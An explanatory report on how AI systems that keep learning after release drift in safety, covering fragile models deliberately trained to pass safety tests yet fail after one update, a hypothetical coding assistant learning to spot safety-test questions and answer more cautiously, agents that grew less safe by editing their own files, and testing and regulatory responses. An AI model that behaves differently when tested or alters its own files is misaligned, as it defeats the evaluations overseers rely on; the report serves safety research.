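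The chance of harm may also rise as the model moves away from its starting point. Bach and colleagues describe work by Peng and colleagues, who made random changes to the weights of aligned models. Small changes left the models safe, but beyond a certain distance their safety collapsed. Hundreds of harmless updates could therefore bring a model close to that distance without any visible effect. In Shao and colleagues' self-training runs, however, safety declined gradually from step to step, which doesn't fit this pattern. Their customer-service agent fits the idea of a single harmful event much better.

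Drift can happen, but its rate in a product with millions of users is unknown. The self-training runs lasted 200 steps with no attempt to correct drift along the way, and Cursor hasn't published safety measurements for its successive versions.

### Leaving out the riskiest examples

One remedy is to repeat the safety training after each update. Chen and colleagues argue that alignment has to be a continuing process in any case, because laws and social norms change and people discover new failures. Their loss function combines satisfying people's current preferences with staying close to earlier aligned versions of the model. Repeated safety training requires suitable data at every update, and the repair can be superficial. In one experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, further safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model look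 aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

Bach and colleagues try to prevent the damage instead, and they need no safety data to do it. They suspected that some training examples do much more harm than others, and that the size of an example's gradient could identify them:

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)‖

A large gradient (Gᵢ) means that training on the example would change the model's current behavior a lot. To test how such examples affect safety, researchers trained models on 3,000 examples from the Dolly dataset, choosing those with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median, or a random set. They then counted how often the models gave unsafe answers to 520 harmful requests. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, the rate rose from 2.1% before training to 18.4% with the large-gradient examples, 12.7% with the random ones and 5.8% with those near the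 median.

The method built on this finding takes a batch of 100 examples and drops those with an unusually high or low loss, which leaves about 68. It then computes the gradient size for each remaining example and trains on the 20 whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

Bach and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters on four data sets in a row: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. These are the rates of unsafe answers, averaged over the four stages:

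| Method | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for moving away from the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

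O-LoRA restricts each new task's weight changes to directions at right angles to those used for earlier tasks. It performs closest to the new method, and on Qwen3 the two are practically equal. Elastic weight consolidation helped Llama only a little, probably because the weights that matter for earlier tasks aren't necessarily the ones that matter for refusals.

Along with the safety gain, average task accuracy rose from 59.1% to 60.9% on Qwen2.5 and from 54.2% to 58.1% on Qwen3, and stayed about the same on Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with choosing those with mid-sized gradients. Limiting the size of each gradient step, a common and simpler technique, reduced unsafe answers on Qwen2.5 only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Taking smaller steps on bad examples is therefore not enough, and the choice of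 training examples matters.

The examples that the method rejects tend to have very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, but their content isn't especially harmful. Aligned models tend to write at length. This could be a problem for a specialist that only gives short answers, such as codes for invoices. The method picks examples relative to the rest of the batch, so it will train on some examples even if they all have large gradients.

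It also increases training time by about half, and it doesn't fully preserve safety. Llama's average of 18.3% is much lower than 44.2%, but the rate before any training was 3.2%. The results varied a lot between stages, and four tasks are very few compared with a thousand updates. The main safety tests measured responses to harmful requests, so they don't show whether the method would prevent emergent misalignment or keep an agent honest at work. The method works by choosing training examples, so it can't help agents like those in SEABench, which became less safe by editing their own files.

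## Testing and regulating a system that keeps changing

Safety test results apply to the version of a system that the testers examined, and a system that trains on its users' work starts to differ from that version with its first update.

### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. After release, CodeBot updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so those findings may no longer hold. If the developer froze the weights, the findings would hold until the next version.

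Over the next six months, security researchers discuss their work with CodeBot, and it gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Other users argue when it refuses a request. Many have good reasons, so CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies the user, and it refuses less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and answer them more cautiously. The evaluators' report is now wrong, even though nobody attacked the system.

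The first two changes are quite plausible, given how easily ordinary training weakens refusals. The third requires CodeBot to train on test questions or similar ones. That could happen if evaluators tried to keep up by constantly testing the live system, so they should test a copy with its learning switched off.

The Initiative says such an evaluation has a half-life. If each update again has a 0.1% chance of causing an unnoticed harmful change, the test result has an even chance of still being valid after 693 updates, since 0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5. At Cursor's fastest rate, that is about 144 days, so an annual audit would probably be out of date before the next one.

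The Initiative applies this argument only to changes in weights. These are harder to repair than changes in memory, because a developer can delete a bad document from a system's memory but can't reliably remove an unwanted behavior from its weights. However, test results can become outdated after either kind of change, as they did for the agents in SEABench.

### What output tests can't detect

Yavuz Bakman, Duygu Nur Yaldiz and colleagues prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing only a model's outputs, even with unlimited questions, cannot certify that the model will stay safe through later updates.

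The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce identical outputs. Take a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. With weights of (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), it returns its input unchanged, so no question can tell the two versions apart. Now train both for one step on the same harmless example, with an input of 1 and a target of 0.9. The error is 0.1. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent makes these changes:

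w₁ ← w₁ − 0.01 w₂
w₂ ← w₂ − 0.01 w₁

The first network ends at (0.99, 0.99) and multiplies its input by 0.98. The second ends at (9.999, 0) and outputs 0 for everything.

The general proof does this by inserting a matrix and its inverse between two layers. The matrices cancel out in the network's outputs but not in its gradients. Someone who chooses the matrix carefully can make one training step on harmless data produce a particular forbidden answer, and a wider network has room for more such answers.

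The theorem assumes squared-error loss, plain gradient descent and an update to two linear layers at the end of the network. The harmless data must also produce some error and overlap with the forbidden question in the network's internal representation. Real training usually takes many steps and uses a more elaborate version of gradient descent. More importantly, the theorem shows only that a well-behaved model can have a fragile twin. It doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce one, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that it does.

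They built fragile language models on purpose. Their training loss rewarded a model for behaving safely now and for behaving badly after one gradient step on 32 examples from Alpaca, the collection of ordinary instructions. These are the results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights:

| Model and update | Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | Correct trivia answers | Score on private facts it should withhold |
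|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before any update | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary, after a step on Alpaca | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0 |
| Fragile, before any update | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| Fragile, after a step on Alpaca | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1 |
| Fragile, after a step on Dolly | 22.3% | 52.6% | 1 |
| Fragile, after a step on school maths | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

The fragile model did about as well as the ordinary one at first. After a single training step, it answered most of the harmful requests, while the ordinary model hardly changed. The effect depended on the training data, and school maths barely triggered it. The method didn't work at all with a step size ten times smaller.

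These fragile models aren't identical to the ordinary ones, so a broad enough test might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that someone building such a model could train it to pass any fixed benchmark. That is true if the test is published, but it would be much harder if the evaluators kept the questions secret.

The proof is an objection to testing a model once and assuming that later versions will also be safe, but not to testing every new version after training. It also matters to a company that builds on another firm's model, since the supplier could have planted a failure of this kind. The company could train a copy on its own harmless data and repeat the safety tests. That would have revealed the fragility of this Llama model if the data resembled Alpaca or Dolly, but probably not if it consisted of maths problems.

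### Testing where a system is heading

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose that evaluators study the path a system takes as it learns. They include systems that learn from a long conversation or from stored notes, as well as those that change their weights. In their notation, a system's answer to input x comes from the probabilities

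p(· | z, x)

where z is everything the system carries over from its past, such as notes, earlier messages and weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so one round of tests can describe it for every user. In a learning system z depends on each copy's history, and two customers can end up with quite different products.

Evaluators would therefore run many copies of the system through long simulated histories. Some histories would use scripted tasks, some would include simulated users who react to the system's answers, and in others the system would choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and run ordinary tests of what the system can do and how it tends to behave. With CodeBot, they might simulate six months of work for a thousand different teams and find that it comes to refuse fewer requests mainly when working with teams that argue a lot.

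The same records could train a monitor, a program that uses a system's current state and upcoming inputs to predict how its behaviour will change. The monitor might warn the developer if it predicts the same change in a real team's CodeBot.

Pacchiardi and colleagues see two fundamental obstacles. One is that learning may be chaotic, like weather, so tiny differences between two copies grow quickly. If a difference in refusal rates doubled every ten updates, a gap of 0.1 percentage points would reach about 13 points after 70 updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 33 updates.

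The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, some of them rare. If one history in 1,000 leads to a dangerous pattern, testers who simulate 100 histories have a 90% chance of missing it. Even with 3,000, they would miss it about 5% of the time. A product with a million separately learning copies would have about 1,000 dangerous ones. The simulations also need to be long enough. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent behaved safely until about round 60 of 100, so testers who stopped at round 50 would have missed the unsafe behaviour.

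Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers could make prediction easier with update rules that shrink the differences between copies, limits on how much a system can learn before somebody checks it, and automatic switches that pause or reverse learning when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable. They argue for research and report no experiments of their own, so nobody yet knows how far ahead such a monitor could forecast.

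They also argue that running full tests after every update is infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt separately to each user. That seems right for a million personal assistants. A company that adds one shared specialist sub-model each night has a much easier job, because it has several hours to examine only one new component.

### Measuring small changes

A company whose AI system keeps learning after release needs to know whether a lower safety score reflects a real change or just noise. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, addresses this problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026). His method treats a safety test like a laboratory scale, which needs to be checked against its own readings and against known weights.

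Kaplan wrote 30 questions about accepting human oversight and 30 about self-interest, such as whether a model would take more access than its task requires. Each question comes in six wordings. He added 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. Another language model labels the answers, and the analysis compares two versions of a model question by question.

To find the rate of false alarms, he had each version answer everything twice and compared the two sets of answers, since any difference between them had to be noise. On self-interest, 2 of 40 unchanged versions appeared to have changed, as expected from a test at the usual 5% level. The figures were 1 of 40 for oversight and none for harmful requests.

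Sensitivity depends on the standard error, which measures how much a result varies by chance. The smallest drift that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

For self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 percentage points with Qwen3.5-9B when reasoning was switched on (so that it works through a question before answering). It was 6.5 to 11 points with Qwen without reasoning and with Llama 3.1, whose answers varied more. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. To distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

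Kaplan then created drift of known strength by training the models on 6,000 medical answers, with a varying share of subtly harmful ones. The table shows how many points Qwen's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest changed, compared with training on correct advice only:

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
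| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on data that was 75% harmful advice looked unchanged with reasoning on, but did 30 points worse with reasoning off. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, possibly because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly altered how the model answers directly. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so they should test a model with reasoning on and off.

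The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that developers will eventually also monitor a model's internal workings, checking after every update whether the parts that produce refusals are still there. Kaplan's results partly support this, because his internal measurements moved steadily with the share of harmful training data even when the model's answers did not. But training on correct advice alone moved the internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful content did. A company that treated every movement in this measure as a warning would get many false alarms from harmless updates.

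Nightly testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, a system that never changes would still trigger about 18 a year on each set of questions. With three independent sets, there would be at least one false alarm on about one night in seven. Repeating the test to confirm each alarm would cut false alarms to roughly one a year per set, but it would also lower the chance of catching a drift at the minimum detectable size from 80% to 64%.

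A test that only compares each night's version with the previous night's can also miss slow drift. If a score falls by 0.1 points a night, no single comparison is likely to detect it, but the score will have fallen by about 36 points after a year. The company should therefore also compare each version with the one it first approved. It should keep using the same version of the language model that labels the answers, since a change in the labeller could look like a change in the system.

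The instrument has been tested only on two models with 8 to 9 billion weights, and only on drift that Kaplan induced deliberately. It can't detect a change in behaviour that its questions don't cover, or one that doesn't show up because the model detects the test and responds differently.

### Test, keep and delete

A system built from specialists allows some fairly simple safeguards. The company can train each new specialist separately, run task and safety tests with it attached, and add it to the library only if it passes. Cursor does something like this with whole versions of Composer, and microfitting's design includes a similar test for each new training recipe.

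The company can also keep every version. A microfitting adapter takes up 25.4 megabytes, so saving one specialist every night for a year needs about 9 gigabytes, compared with 207,000 gigabytes for nightly copies of the full base model. If the system also records which specialists it loaded for each answer, engineers can trace a complaint to a specialist that likely caused the problem and switch it off within minutes.

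Storing each specialist in a separate file partly addresses the Initiative's worry about removing bad habits from weights, because the company can delete the file that contains the habit. But the errors can remain in other specialists. Suppose a specialist gives slightly wrong tax advice for three weeks, and the system trains later specialists on conversations containing that advice. Deleting the first specialist doesn't correct the later ones. The company needs a record of which data went into each specialist so that it can find and retrain the affected ones.

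These safeguards are weaker when the system loads several specialists at once. With a library of 100 and up to three loaded together, the number of possible combinations is

100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,750

Testing the specialists one at a time covers 100 of these combinations, or 0.06%. Kaplan's three sets of questions, each answered twice, produce 790 answers, so running them on every combination would produce about 132 million answers. The specialist trained the next night would add another 5,051 combinations. Even these totals assume that the system always combines a given group of specialists in the same proportions, but many routers vary the proportions with each request.

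If 3,000 randomly chosen combinations all pass, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all combinations are faulty. That would still allow up to 166 faulty ones, and a popular kind of request might use one of them. The company would do better to test the combinations that the router chooses most often and block the rest until they have been tested. Loading only one specialist at a time would avoid the problem but lose whatever accuracy merging adds.

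### Planned changes under European law

Lawmakers have to decide how much a product can change before it needs a new approval. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications and trains a new specialist sub-model every night on recruiters' decisions from that day. The EU's AI Act generally classifies software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, so the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

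Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a change made after release is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If every nightly specialist counted as a substantial modification, the company would need 365 assessments a year, which would make the product impractical.

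The EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Under *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, changes to the algorithm and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. Article 43(4) makes this binding and requires the provider to describe the changes in its technical documentation.

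It is less clear what it means to determine a nightly specialist in advance. The company can fix the source of the data, the size of the adapter, the kinds of job it covers and the tests it must pass, but it can't know the weights that training will produce. The sensible reading is probably that the company must set limits on the system's behaviour and show that its procedure keeps every specialist within them. The company could then add a specialist for ranking nurses to one for ranking accountants without a new assessment, if the plan covered both. A specialist that decides which current employees to dismiss would need a new assessment because it would give the software a new purpose.

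The number of possible combinations of specialists is a problem here too. An assessment that tested each specialist separately would not show how the system behaves when it uses three together.

Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. In the recruitment example, the software puts certain applicants at the bottom of the list, and recruiters never read their applications. The night's training data then contains no evidence that any of them were good, so the next specialist learns the same bias. One remedy is to show recruiters a few randomly chosen applications and train on their decisions about these as well.

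The company has some time to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

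Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, including the large language model underneath the recruitment software. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another firm's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²³. Training a specialist sub-model each night for four processor-hours, at 400 trillion operations a second, uses about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a night. Even if regulators added up every night's training, the company would take about 158 years to reach the threshold.

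The amount of compute used to update a model is a poor measure of how the update affects its safety. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it for less than 20 cents. A compute threshold may be a reasonable way to decide who has built a substantially new model, but it can't be used to identify updates that make a model unsafe.

### Planned changes in the United States

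The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device with AI software. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

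Suppose a program that finds broken bones in X-rays adds a specialist every night to adjust to images from hospitals' scanners. The plan could limit the specialists to certain types of scanner and require each one to find at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of images before it is added to the library. A specialist that looked for tumours would fall outside the plan, however well it performed.

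This is probably the best existing model for regulating specialist sub-models, because the regulator approves the test along with the change. It suits a narrow device with a measurable task. But a general assistant has too many uses for a manufacturer to list every change and test in advance, and the agency recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific modifications.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

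The recruitment company would be well below this threshold. If a frontier developer added a specialist to its model every night, one new adapter would probably not count as a substantial modification, but 365 of them might change the model a lot. A developer that assessed each update separately might therefore never have to publish another report. It could reasonably base its criterion on the total change in behaviour since the last report instead.

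### Who is responsible for what a system learns

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an essay for the online legal publication Lawfare, Georgetown University law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that such systems could undermine much of this approach to regulation. Rules based on training compute, including those in SB 53 and the AI Act, assume that the computing used before release roughly indicates what a model can do. That assumption becomes less reliable if models gain abilities in use. Audits before release have the same weakness, because a model could pass a test on biological weapons and later acquire the relevant knowledge while working at a pharmaceutical company.

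Liability is even harder to assign. In one example, a developer takes effective steps to prevent a model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate by using it in a certain way. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have noticed it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns, and the software company is somewhere between the two.

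Today, the firms that understand models best also decide what the models can do, which makes these firms a natural target for regulation. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could separate this expertise from control over what models can do. That separation would also weaken rules that regulate a developer's general practices instead of particular models, since important changes could happen after the developer's work is finished. He expects pressure for continuous monitoring, rules about individual copies, and limits on how developers let models change, but warns that monitoring each person's copy would raise serious privacy concerns.

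Existing rules cover part of this. The European exception limits how models can change by requiring an assessment of the planned changes before release, although providers of software for uses such as recruitment do this assessment themselves. The American device plans are stricter, because a regulator has to authorise them. In the insurance example, the software company could promise to test every update for racial discrimination and block those that fail. It would then be fair to hold the company responsible if it skipped the test. If companies also kept detailed logs of what a model learned, as the Initiative proposes, a court could trace the cause more easily.

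This works best when the company runs the system on its own servers, as Cursor does. Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether future models will learn on company servers or on users' own computers, and acknowledges that any prediction is speculative. If an insurance agent trains specialists on a personal machine, the software company may never see the updates. In that case, it couldn't test them before use or delete one that turned out to discriminate.
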